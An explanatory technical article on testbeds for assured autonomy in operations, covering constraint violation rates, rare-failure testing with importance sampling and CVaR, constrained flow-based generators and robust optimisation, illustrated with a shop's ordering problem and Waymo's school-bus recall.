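# Testbeds for assured autonomy: measuring constraint satisfaction, rare failures and decision quality under distribution shift

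## What assured autonomy is and what its testbeds are meant to measure

Assured autonomy means letting an AI system act on its own in an operation such as a supply chain, transport network or power grid, with evidence that it stays within hard limits, that it withstands changed conditions, and that people can monitor it, restore it after a fault and audit what it did. The phrase is also used more loosely in computing, as in Kuhn's *Challenges of Assured Autonomy*, which applies it to the verification, testing and assurance of autonomous systems in general. The narrower sense comes from operations research, which applies mathematics to decisions about stock, routes, staffing and generating capacity. In December 2025 Dai, Simchi-Levi, Wu and Xie published a research agenda for assured autonomy, which they revised in May 2026. It calls for testbeds, among other things. A testbed is a shared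 environment with fixed tasks, disturbances and scoring rules in which researchers can compare systems.

### From advice to action

Operations research began by supplying advice. A model predicted demand, an optimisation program turned the prediction into a plan, and a manager read the plan and decided what to do. Under partial automation, an AI system proposes an action, and a guardrail (a rule outside the model that blocks or limits its actions) checks the proposal before it takes effect. Under full autonomy, the system places orders, routes vehicles or dispatches power without anyone reading the plan first.

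Some retailers are beginning to let AI decide what to order and even make deals with suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), though part of the evidence comes from firms that sell the software, and a chain such as Guitar Center still uses ordinary purchase orders. Dai and colleagues describe a similar shift in power grids. Operators used to receive recommended adjustments and carry them out by hand, but wind, solar and fast-acting devices at the edge of the grid are now pushing that work towards automatic controllers.

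A system that runs without human review loses a filter on its errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful as a coding assistant, because a programmer reviews each suggestion and can reject the bad ones. If the same system runs unattended, each of those failures takes effect.

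Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether models with higher average scores behave more reliably. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, on general assistant work such as web research and on simulated customer service for an airline. Each model attempted every task five times, and in further runs the researchers reworded the instructions, injected faults or changed data formats. Over those 24 months, the models became substantially more accurate, but their combined reliability score rose only a little.

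Rabanser and colleagues deliberately kept safety out of that combined score, because a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average. Their separate safety score is one minus the product of how often a system breaks a rule and the average severity of its breaches, on a scale up to 1. Minor breaches (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks and maximum damage (severity 1) in 1% of tasks both give a score of 0.99, which is a good reason to publish frequency and severity separately, as they also do. A small sample can also miss rare failures. Their customer-service set has 26 tasks, so five attempts at each make 130 trials, and a system that fails once in a thousand independent trials would pass all 130 about 88% of the time.

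Driverless taxis can also have a good average safety record on public roads and still repeatedly break a specific rule. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, claims 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and independent analyses support its claim to be safer than human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Yet by December 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, one of them while a pupil was still in the road. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo said the defect was that cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing lights would set off again before the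 bus had switched the lights off or pulled in its stop arm.

These violations are rare relative to the number of school bus encounters. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo cites thousands of encounters a week across the United States, while Austin had 23 violations on record by late January 2026 and Atlanta had nine. Even at only two thousand encounters a week, twenty school weeks would produce 40,000 encounters, and 32 violations would be fewer than one in a thousand. This figure is rough because the two districts count only their own buses, while Waymo counts encounters nationwide. Given more than 100 million miles of driving and about two million more each week, NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened elsewhere.

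The regulator treated the failure as a defect even though one that rare barely affects crash statistics. It returned to the issue on 9 November 2026 with an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo declared its software fix complete. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

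### More autonomy, more structure

Dai and colleagues base their agenda on what they call the autonomy paradox, the idea that an AI system needs more formal structure, explicit constraints and attention to rare losses as people give it more freedom to act. "Paradox" may be too strong a word. A junior buyer can rely on judgement if a manager signs every order, but a program that sends orders overnight without review needs a written spending limit.

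They require five properties. Feasibility means that the system's actions satisfy every structural constraint (explained below). Robustness means that the system still performs after a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was built on and those it meets in use. Detectability means that someone can tell when the system has left the conditions for which its builders validated it, for example from repeated near-breaches of a limit or growing swings in its orders. Recoverability means that a fallback, such as a conservative ordering rule or a handover to a person, is in place before anyone needs it. Auditability means that an investigator can trace an action back to what produced it.

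A structural constraint is a condition that must hold for an action or scenario to be possible or permitted. For example, tonight's stock must equal this morning's stock plus deliveries minus sales, and a plan that breaks this equation is impossible. Capacity limits are also structural constraints. A semantic constraint concerns qualities people would like an output to have, such as courtesy in a message to a supplier. A curt message is worse, but the goods can still arrive. Stopping for a school bus is a less clear case, since a car can physically drive on. It counts as a structural constraint because driving on is not permitted, and it was handled that way in the recall.

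A program can often check whether an output satisfies a structural constraint, but assessing courtesy requires a judge. An output is feasible when it satisfies every structural constraint. The violation rate is the share of outputs, or of steps in a run, that break at least one constraint. If every plan has 100 steps and breaks a limit at exactly one of them, the violation rate is 1% by step and 100% by plan.

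Much of the agenda concerns generators, which are learned models that produce scenarios, trajectories or plans. Many generators draw new random numbers throughout the process, so two runs of the same request can produce a feasible plan and an infeasible one. Dai and colleagues favour flow-based generators, which draw one random starting point and move it to an output along a deterministic differential equation. Anyone who keeps the starting point and the solver settings can replay the output, which helps with audits. Determinism does less for safety, and Dai and colleagues concede that it guarantees nothing on its own and can spread mistakes faster if the constraints are written wrongly. They also concede that other families of generator can run deterministically.

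### What the testbeds would measure

Computer vision and language modelling advanced when researchers shared datasets, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) benefited from shared simulated environments. Dai and colleagues want the equivalent for autonomous operations. They call for testbeds for constraint-preserving generation, tail-aware stress testing, and decision quality under shift, with scores for regret, stability, violation rates and worst-case performance. They reject likelihood, the probability a model assigns to real data, as a sufficient score by itself, though it is a common measure of generators. A generator can score well on likelihood and still occasionally produce an impossible scenario, such as one in which stock appears from nowhere.

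The violation rate is the natural score for constraint-preserving generation. Stress testing focuses on tail events, the rare outcomes with the highest losses. Ordinary test runs seldom produce one, so testers may use importance sampling, which draws more test cases from dangerous regions and reweights them to estimate the true failure probability. Alternatively, they can estimate a nominal probability distribution of conditions from past data and search for the most damaging distribution near it. The nearby distributions that the test treats as possible form the ambiguity set. To measure the tail, testers can use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss across a given worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

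Regret, the score for decisions after a shift, measures how much worse a decision is than the best one for the conditions that actually applied. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a vision statement from operations management researchers, gives a reason to score decisions. It argues that decision quality is the core driver of a supply chain's performance, and that AI can miss this quality if it only minimises a loss function.

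A test can measure stability only if it is closed-loop, meaning that each decision changes the situation the system faces next. In a supply chain, for example, today's order determines tomorrow's stock. If every firm overreacts slightly to the orders it receives, the swings in orders grow from one firm to the next, even though each order looked sensible to whoever placed it.

Dai and colleagues' paper is conceptual, and they do not build such a testbed. They suggest studying AI agents in an online version of the Beer Game, a classic supply-chain exercise. They say what testbeds should measure but do not specify the tasks, disturbances or pass marks. The three things they want measured bear mostly on feasibility and robustness, two of the five properties. A system could score well on all three and still leave its operators unable to notice a fault or recover from it.

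Data are another obstacle, because companies hold plenty of operational records but rarely curate them to expose the constraints, regime changes and rare events that a tester needs. A digital twin, a simulated copy of a real operation, does not automatically fill this gap. Dai and colleagues warn that without deliberate stress tests it reinforces average-case behaviour.

### A shop that orders once a day

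For example, a shop orders stock of one product each day before it knows that day's demand. Past sales suggest that demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, called the nominal distribution. Each leftover unit costs 1 and each missing unit costs 9.

Suppose the shop plans to order q units and is considering one more. The extra unit costs 1 if demand is q or less, and saves 9 if demand is higher. If F(q) is the probability that demand is at most q, ordering more pays as long as 9 × (1 − F(q)) is greater than F(q), so the shop should stop where F(q) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. On a normal curve, that point is 1.2816 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 100 + 1.2816 × 20, or about 125.6 units.

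The height of the standard normal curve at 1.2816, φ(1.2816), is 0.1755, so the expected shortage is 20 × (0.1755 − 1.2816 × 0.1), about 0.947 units a day. Expected leftovers are the 25.63 units of safety stock plus that shortage, or 26.58 units. The expected cost is then 26.58 + 9 × 0.947, about 35.1 a day. Ordering the average demand of 100 would cost 79.8 a day, more than twice as much, so a shop with an excellent forecast can still order badly.

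The order with the lowest expected cost may not be feasible. If the product comes in whole units, an order of 125.6 violates a structural constraint, but 126 costs less than 0.01 more. A delivery van that holds only 110 units raises the cost noticeably, because the best feasible order is then 110, at an expected cost of 49.6. A test that scored cost without checking feasibility would still rank the infeasible order of 125.6 first.

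Without the van, orders of 125.6 and 150 are both feasible. The larger order costs 50.4 a day on average, against 35.1 for the smaller. But on one day in a thousand, the smaller order costs the shop about 326 or more, and the larger about 120 or more. A shopkeeper can tolerate either, but the stakes are higher for a grid controller. One that costs 30 on 999 days and 5,000 on the thousandth averages just under 35 a day, close to the average for the smaller order, but the thousandth day may be a blackout.

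Both kinds of test can miss a shift in demand. If mean demand drifts up to 130 while the shop keeps ordering 125.6, the order is as feasible as before, so the violation rate does not change. A stress test built around the old distribution also gives the same results. But the best order is now 155.6, and the shop runs short on about 59% of days, up from 10%.

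## Theory: what can be guaranteed about constraints

Testers can count violations only in the outputs they have drawn, but a guarantee also covers future outputs, so it has to follow from how the generator works. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) favours flow-based generators, which are a useful case because it is fairly easy to see where a guarantee comes from and where it stops applying.

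### From a random start to an output

Take a generator that produces daily stock records with four numbers: opening stock, arrivals, sales and closing stock. It begins by drawing four random numbers, typically from a normal distribution, and treats them as the position of a point in four dimensions. A neural network takes that position and a clock time and returns a velocity, meaning a direction and a speed. The generator moves the point a little way at that velocity, computes a new velocity at the new position, and carries on until the clock has run from 0 to 1. The point's final position is the record. In symbols,

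dX/dt = v(X, t)

where X is the position, t is the clock time, and v is the velocity field, which assigns a velocity to every position and time. If the velocity changes smoothly enough with position, every start has exactly one path, as Cheng, Zhu and Xie explain in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (2026). Two paths therefore never merge.

*Let the Dynamics Flow* (Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues, 2026) describes flow matching, a common method for training the network to predict velocities from data. The trainer draws a random start a and a real record b, picks a random time t, and computes the point (1 − t)a + tb on the straight line between them. The network learns to predict b − a, the direction of the line, from that point and the time. Many lines pass close to each point, so the network learns their average direction. Moving many random starts along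 these average directions produces a set of points that resembles the data.

A flow's clock measures progress through generation, not real time. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues use both kinds of time. At each moment of a robot's movement, their flow runs from 0 to 1 to produce the robot's next velocity. Dai and colleagues argue that in operations, feasibility must hold along the whole trajectory and not just at its end. That is right for a shop's stock over a year, but a half-generated record doesn't have to make sense, because nobody acts on it. Keeping the sample inside the permitted region throughout generation is one way to make sure that it ends there.

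### Staying inside the permitted region

Nothing in the flow equation itself keeps a path in the permitted region, as Cont (2026) points out in *Reflected diffusions, no-flux continuity equations and confined Lagrangian flows in bounded domains*. The velocity field has to do it. Let n(x) be the direction that points straight out of the region at a boundary point x. A path that starts inside never leaves if, at every boundary point and every time,

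v(x, t) · n(x) ≤ 0

which means that the velocity there points inward or along the boundary. If a van holds 110 units, for instance, the velocity of a load that has reached 110 must be zero or negative. Where several limits meet at a corner, the velocity must respect each of them. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) restates the general result, Nagumo's theorem, which makes a tangent condition of this kind both necessary and sufficient. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (2026) extends it to regions with infinitely many limits, provided that their boundary is well behaved.

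The starting point must also lie inside the region, which is unlikely if it is drawn from a normal distribution. If a record has 20 quantities that cannot be negative, a draw from a standard normal distribution satisfies all 20 limits about one time in a million. *Reflected Flow Matching* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) therefore draws the starting point from a distribution that lies within the region, and cancels the outward part of the velocity whenever a path reaches the boundary.

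*SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) instead adds a correction that brings the path into the region within a finite time and then holds it there, with a safety margin. It relies on a barrier function, which is positive inside the region, zero on its boundary and negative outside. *AegisFlow* (2026) also applies barrier functions to flow matching, which restrict the velocity before the path reaches the boundary. For the van, the rule might limit the load's growth rate to twice the remaining room, so a load of 100 can grow at a rate of at most 20, a load of 109 at a rate of at most 2, and a load of 110 not at all.

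Ordinary training does not guarantee the boundary condition. It reduces the average squared error of the velocity, and Xie and colleagues prove that a small average error keeps the generated distribution close to the real one. But the condition applies to every boundary point, so a network can have a tiny average error and still push paths outward along a stretch of boundary that the training data rarely approach. The soft version of Pérez-Dattari and colleagues' method discourages forbidden velocities by adding a penalty to the training loss, while the hard version builds the restriction into the network's architecture, so that it holds regardless of training.

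### What finite steps break

A computer cannot follow a curved path exactly. It takes short straight steps, and a straight step along a curved boundary ends outside it.

Suppose a generator produces settings for an inverter, a device that feeds solar power into the grid. The inverter's real power P and reactive power Q must satisfy P² + Q² ≤ 1 in suitable units, so the permitted region is a disc. The velocity at (P, Q) is (−Q, P), which is at right angles to the radius. On the boundary it therefore points along the circle, so the boundary condition holds and the exact path from (1, 0) stays on the circle. But a solver that takes a straight step of 0.1 from there ends up √(1 + 0.1²), or about 1.005, from the centre. After ten steps, the distance is 1.051, about 5% over the limit. Smaller steps reduce the violation but don't remove it. A hundred steps of 0.01 cover the same time and end 0.5%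 over.

Cancelling the outward velocity would not help here, because the velocity has no outward part. The solver has to move the point back inside the limit after each step or leave a margin. A path that starts at radius 0.95 ends at 0.9985 after ten steps, just inside the limit. A different velocity field would need a different margin.

Linear equations are easier to preserve. If every velocity changes opening stock plus arrivals by the same amount as sales plus closing stock, straight steps of any length preserve the stock balance, apart from rounding error. But a straight step can break a linear inequality even when the exact path satisfies it. For example, with a velocity of 20 × (110 − x), a load that starts at 100 approaches 110 and never passes it, but a single solver step of 0.1 takes the load to 120.

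Xie and colleagues distinguish this solver error from error in the learned velocity. A testbed could separate the two by rerunning from the same starting points with much finer steps. Violations that disappear came from the solver, and the rest came from the learned velocity.

### Three promises that need separate scores

Dai and colleagues write a structural constraint as h(x) ≤ 0, where x is a scenario and h(x) is the amount by which it exceeds a limit. For the van, h(x) = x − 110. A developer might promise any of the following:

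- Every sample is feasible, so h(x) ≤ 0 for every output.
- Samples are feasible with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small permitted failure rate.
- The average violation is at most δ. The score for each output is its excess over the limit, or zero if it has none.

A generator can meet one of these guarantees and not another. Suppose one generator overloads the van by 1 unit in 100 plans out of 1,000, and a second overloads it by 100 units in one plan out of 1,000. Both have an average violation of 0.1 units. But the first produces feasible plans 90% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time, so only the second meets a 99% requirement, even though its one failure is 100 times as large as any of the first's. Neither generator guarantees that every sample is feasible.

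The average score counts outputs within the limit as zero so that they can't cancel out violations. Otherwise, a generator that is 10 units under the limit on half of all days and 10 units over it on the other half would have an average violation of zero. Even with this rule, a low average doesn't rule out frequent small breaches. If the average excess is 0.1, at most 10% of outputs can exceed the limit by one unit or more, but all of them could exceed it by 0.1 units.

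Dai and colleagues give each constraint its own permitted failure rate, so the guarantee for the whole plan weakens as the number of constraints grows. If a plan has 50 constraints and satisfies each with probability 99.9%, the chance that it satisfies all of them could be as low as 95%, which happens when no two constraints fail together.

The guarantee also weakens as decisions accumulate. With a 99.9% chance of a feasible order each day and independent days, the chance of a year without a violation is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. A controller that decides every hour makes 8,760 decisions a year, so at the same 99.9% per decision its chance of a year without a violation is about one in 6,400. For a 99% chance of a year without a violation with daily decisions, the shop would need a daily failure rate of about one in 36,000.

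Real failures are seldom independent. If they cluster, more years pass without a violation, but the remaining years have more violations each. Whatever the pattern, if the chance of failure is 0.1% on each of 365 days, the chance of a year without a violation is between 63.5% and 99.9%. But in a closed loop the daily failure rate may rise, because one bad order can leave the shop in a state where the next is more likely to fail. A testbed should therefore report how many whole runs had no violations, as well as how many steps had none.

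### Putting a price on violations during training

Lagrangian training is one way to pursue a guarantee that constraints hold on average. The trainer assigns a weight to each constraint and adds the weighted violations to the training loss. After a round of training, the trainer raises the weight of any constraint the model still violates and lowers the weight of those it satisfies by a margin.

*Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* (Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro, 2024) applies this to diffusion models, which learn to generate data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise. The constraints require the model's distribution to stay within a set distance of chosen reference distributions. The paper uses image classes that are under-represented in the training data as references, to make the model generate them more often. It also uses the output of an existing model as a reference,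 to keep training on new data from erasing what that model could already do.

If some model satisfies all the constraints with room to spare, the right Lagrange multipliers (the weights on the constraints) provably recover the best constrained model exactly. That model samples from a mixture in which the original data have weight 1 and each reference distribution has a weight equal to its constraint's multiplier. With one constraint and a multiplier of 0.25, for instance, 80% of outputs follow the original data and 20% follow the reference. A real network achieves this only approximately.

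The mixture also shows why the method cannot certify a stock balance. Suppose 2% of the original records do not balance and all the reference records do. With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.25, 1.6% of the mixture still does not balance, and no finite multiplier reduces that share to zero. This is not a flaw in the method, which was designed to correct unfair sampling, but it supports Dai and colleagues' view that much of the research on constrained diffusion deals with semantic constraints.

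Updating the dual variables is also slow, because the trainer must generate complete samples for each update to estimate the violations. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) moves the updates into sampling, so the sampler can respond to a violation while it is still producing the output.

### Repairing a record

A developer can also repair the generator's output without changing the generator. Suppose the generator returns a record with opening stock of 40, arrivals of 80, sales of 100 and closing stock of 23. The closing stock should be 40 + 80 − 100 = 20, so the record is off by 3 units.

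Projection replaces an infeasible output with the nearest feasible one. Distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so spreading the 3-unit correction equally over all four entries gives a smaller distance than putting it all on one. Opening stock and arrivals each rise by 0.75, to 40.75 and 80.75, while sales and closing stock each fall by 0.75, to 99.25 and 22.25. The repaired record balances and lies 1.5 from the original. Changing only the closing stock, to 20, would also balance the record, but at a distance of 3.

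The nearest balanced record is not always the most sensible one. Yesterday's closing count fixed the opening stock at 40, and a repair that moves it to 40.75 breaks the link between the two days. The repair also produces fractions of units, and rounding them unbalances the record again. The rounded record is 41, 81, 99 and 22, but 41 + 81 − 99 is 23. Four balanced records in whole numbers are equally near, each changing three of the four entries by one unit, so the developer needs a further rule to choose between them. If the opening stock must stay at 40, the only one left is 40, 81, 99 and 22.

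More training would not make a flow produce whole numbers. Its paths never merge, so it spreads a range of starting points over a range of values, and the probability of producing any exact whole number, such as 41 units, is zero. Dai and colleagues therefore add a discrete step, in which the flow proposes a scenario and an integer optimisation program enforces the final constraints. They propose logging each repair and treating frequent repairs as a warning, which is sensible because a system that always ends up feasible may be relying heavily on its repair step.

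Rejection discards each infeasible output and draws again, so its outputs follow the original distribution restricted to the feasible set. Projection moves infeasible outputs to the boundary of that set, where they accumulate. If a generator draws delivery sizes from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the van holds 110, about 31% of draws are too large. Projection turns all of these into deliveries of exactly 110, giving an average delivery of 96.0, while the average under rejection is 89.8. Deliveries above 105 make up 40% of the sample after projection but only 13% after rejection.

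The right distribution depends on why the draws were infeasible. If the shop wanted 120 units and the van left full, projection describes the day well. If 120 was an error in the generator, projection falsely shows a full van on almost a third of days. A stress test on the projected sample would then show congestion that the repair had created, so a testbed should record both the raw and the repaired output.

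Rejection can require many draws, and it fails for an exact equation because a continuous generator almost never satisfies one exactly. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) presents a method that needs less computation when some samples do satisfy the constraint. A small network learns the probability that a partly generated sample will end up satisfying the constraint, and the sampler steers towards higher values. With a perfect estimate, this would reproduce the distribution that rejection gives. In one of the paper's tests, on the image generator Stable Diffusion, only 6.1% of the labelled samples met the constraint, so plain rejection would have needed about 16 draws for each one it kept. Because the learned estimate is imperfect, the outputs still need a final check.

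### Does determinism make assurance easier?

The best argument for deterministic generation is that investigators can replay an output. If a planner issues a ruinous order, they can rerun the planner from the stored starting point with one input changed and see whether the fault goes away. If the starting point wasn't stored, they can recover it by running the equation backwards from the output, then measure how unusual it was. They can't recover it this way if a repair step altered the output, because many raw outputs can lead to the same repaired record.

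Random samplers can offer some of this too, because a computer's random numbers normally come from a seed, and an operator who stores the seed can replay the whole run on the same software and hardware. Investigators can use the replay to trace how an output arose, but not to determine whether it was right. Dai and colleagues therefore also ask for correct constraints, stable numerical methods, tests under distribution shift, and monitoring with a fallback.

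Diffusion models can also run deterministically. Cheng and colleagues, whose tutorial shares an author with the agenda, explain that a noisy process and a suitable deterministic flow can have the same distribution at every moment, so removing the noise does not by itself remove constraint violations. If 1% of the noisy sampler's outputs are infeasible and both samplers run exactly, 1% of the deterministic sampler's outputs are infeasible too.

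Cont examines a harder case, in which the noisy paths reflect off the boundary of a permitted region. The deterministic equation has no reflection and often does not need it. No probability crosses the boundary, so the density of points there times their outward velocity must be zero. Where the density is positive, the outward velocity is zero and the boundary condition holds. Cont proves that the deterministic form is sound under stated smoothness conditions, provided the sampler stops slightly before it reaches the data distribution. The argument fails where the density falls to zero at the boundary. In Cont's example, the paths stay inside the region but crowd together without limit near the edge, which violates an assumption of the standard theory.

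Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy pilot, raises a more basic objection in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025). She argues for a moratorium on generative AI in weapon control until researchers can predict its hallucinations, the outputs it fabricates. She extends this to every safety-critical system, meaning any system that could injure or kill people. She would lift the moratorium only once there is a funded national programme to predict such errors and a new science of testing and certification, with physical test ranges. Dai and colleagues cite her to support their diagnosis but conclude that engineers should build generators with more structure.

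Cummings bases part of her case on the claim that neural networks are non-deterministic, giving a different output every time for the same input. This is wrong as a general statement. A trained network performs fixed arithmetic, and a language model's answers vary mainly because the system picks randomly among likely next words. Much of her evidence on reasoning concerns GPT-4, a 2023 model whose error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

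Her argument about prediction is stronger, and it applies to deterministic systems too. She describes self-driving cars that brake hard when there is no obstacle, possibly because of shadows. A deterministic car would brake for the same shadow every time, but its engineers would still not know in advance which shadows would make it brake.

Cummings also acknowledges that such systems cannot mature in simulation alone and need exposure to real conditions. In a later paper, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026), she prefers strict testing and governance to outright bans, partly because the same AI can run in a weapon, a household device or an aircraft's path planner. She still considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons.

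Dai and colleagues' design answers her objection when a program can check the constraint using reliable data. A van's capacity is known, so a guardrail can block every overloaded plan, no matter how erratic the generator is. The design helps much less when the check depends on the system's own perception. In March 2023, a Cruise self-driving car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cummings, the car's sensors had detected the bus, but its software had in effect filtered out the rear section. A safe-distance check could have approved the car's plan, because the part of the bus it was about to hit was missing from the data.

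## Theory: measuring rare failures and worst cases

A guardrail can block only the violations it detects. Testers have to estimate how often other failures happen, which is hard because failures rare enough to tolerate don't show up in most tests.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

If a system fails each run independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n runs without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. This bound is 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 such runs and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. A single failure among the 30,000 raises the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000.

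This assumes that the test conditions follow the same distribution as the real ones, and that nobody changes the system during testing. If a developer repairs a fault and reruns the same 30,000 cases without a failure, the result shows only that the repair works on those cases.

Estimating a failure probability p takes far more runs than bounding it. The estimate from n plain runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which is about 1/√(np) when p is small. If p is 1 in 10,000, a relative standard error of 10% requires about a million runs, about 100 of which should fail. If each run takes a minute, one machine needs almost two years.

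### Drawing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling reduces this number because its test distribution favours dangerous regions, so more of the runs end in failure. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, xᵢ is the condition drawn for run i, and F(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w(x) is the nominal density at x divided by the test density at x. If the tester draws a condition a thousand times as often as it occurs under the nominal distribution, each failure under that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure.

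The shop's daily demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20. If its ordering software fails whenever demand exceeds 174.4 units, it fails on one day in 10,000. A tester who instead draws demand from a normal distribution centred on 174.4, with the same standard deviation, sees a failure in about half the runs. To correct for the shift, the tester weights each failure by the ratio of its original probability density to its shifted one, which is at most about 0.001. Estimating the failure probability with a relative standard error of 10% then takes about 420 runs, compared with a million when demand is drawn from the original distribution.

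But suppose the software also fails when demand drops below 25.6, because the leftovers no longer fit in the cold store. This failure is as likely as the first, so the true failure probability is 2 in 10,000. The test distribution produces such a day about once in 20 trillion draws. Almost every test of 420 runs will therefore give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, with a small standard error and no sign of the second kind of failure. The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because a low-demand failure would have a weight of about a billion if drawn.

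Mixing the two distributions is a partial remedy. The tester draws a share α of the cases from the dangerous region and the rest from the nominal distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α = 0.5. The tester can now find failures at low demand, but not quickly, since the chance of seeing at least one in 420 runs is about 2%.

### A guarantee for a finite number of runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, proposed a bound in April that remains valid when the sampler has missed something. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is no higher than

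p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W = 1/(1 − α) is the largest possible weight. The middle term shrinks when the test distribution matches the failure region well, because the weighted results then vary less. The last term depends only on N, W and β, so good aim doesn't reduce it.

The last term matters a lot for rare failures. With α = 0.5 and β = 5%, it is about 17.2/N, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 172,000 runs even if every run passes. That is almost six times the 30,000 that plain sampling needs. Part of this gap comes from a loose formula, but part is unavoidable. Only the nominal half of the draws can be relied on to find a kind of failure that nobody anticipated, so the 3/n rule still applies to that half. Importance sampling lets testers estimate failures whose location they know with few runs, but ruling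 out other failures still takes many.

Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on two simulated systems. In the first, a car has to brake behind another without hitting it. Under a simplified model that assumed hard braking, a set of starting conditions were all safe, but with gentler braking about 0.85% of them led to a collision. Ten times as many runs cut the gap between the bound and the true value about tenfold (roughly 1/N), compared with about threefold for plain sampling (1/√N).

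The second system was a small quadrotor that had to keep its height between two limits. After a million runs, importance sampling gave a bound of 1.38% and plain sampling gave 1.43%, while the true value was about 1.37%. The region the algorithm had learned to treat as dangerous missed some failures, but the bound held because part of the sample came from the nominal distribution. Both systems fail about once in a hundred runs, so these experiments provide little evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 runs.

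Both tests also randomise only the starting conditions, whereas a closed-loop test of a supply chain draws new demand every day, so the weight of a run is the product of its daily weights. If a tester raises demand by half a standard deviation on each of 30 days, the weights vary so much that a million runs are only as precise as about 550 equally weighted runs (the effective sample size). Testers can instead use search algorithms, covered in a later section, which find failures faster but don't by themselves show how often those failures occur.

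### Averaging over the worst runs

A failure probability treats all failures alike, but CVaR, the average over a given worst share of outcomes, also takes account of their cost.

Suppose 95 of 100 runs each have a loss of 30, four have a loss of 100 and one has a loss of 1,000. The mean loss is (95 × 30 + 4 × 100 + 1,000)/100 = 42.5. The CVaR at the 5% level is the mean of the worst five runs, (4 × 100 + 1,000)/5 = 280. A policy with a loss of 50 on every run has a mean and CVaR of 50, so it is worse on the mean but much better on CVaR.

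The ranking depends on the share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages over. The steady policy ranks higher for any share below 62.5%, and at 62.5% the two policies tie with an average of 50. A testbed that scores policies by CVaR therefore has to fix the share in advance, or developers can choose the share that favors their policy.

An equivalent definition is easier to optimise. For a worst share a, CVaR is the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

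t + (1/a) × E[max(cost − t, 0)]

With a = 0.05 and t = 100, only the worst run exceeds the threshold, by 900. The average excess across all runs is 9, and the formula again gives 100 + 20 × 9 = 280.

CVaR averages the worst runs, so it can hide a single extreme cost. Five runs with a cost of 280 each give the same CVaR as four at 100 and one at 1,000, so test results should also include the worst single cost. CVaR is also hard to estimate from few runs. If a cost of 1,000 has a probability of 1% per run, about 37% of tests with 100 runs will contain no such run. If one of those tests had four runs at 100 and the rest at 30, its CVaR would be 86 instead of 280.

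### A designer against an adversary

All these figures assume that the nominal distribution is right. Distributionally robust optimisation drops that assumption and treats the problem as a game. A designer chooses a decision θ, such as an order quantity. An adversary, who knows θ, then chooses the distribution Q from an ambiguity set that makes the expected cost as high as possible. The designer therefore looks for the θ that solves

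min over θ of max over Q of E[C(θ, x)], with x drawn from Q

where C is the cost and x the conditions. The adversary need not be a real opponent. Dai and colleagues use it to represent nature, an attacker or a change in the data.

CVaR is a game of this kind. Suppose the adversary may multiply the probability of any run by up to 20, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. It does the most damage by giving each of the five worst runs a probability of 20%, which makes the expected cost 280, the CVaR at the 5% level. But this adversary can only reweight outcomes that have already happened, so it cannot produce a run that costs 5,000 if there has never been one.

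*Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) traces distributionally robust optimization to Scarf's 1958 study of the shop's ordering problem. The ambiguity set determines which distributions the adversary may choose. Some sets contain every distribution with a given mean and variance. Others contain every distribution within a given distance of the nominal one, so the result depends on how the designer measures distance. One popular measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same values. A set built with it around past records contains only distributions that give some probability to every recorded value. If demand is continuous, the true distribution gives each exact value a probability of zero, so the set never contains it.

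### Moving demand around

Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it measures how far probability has to move. It is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another:

W(P, Q) = min E|X − Y|

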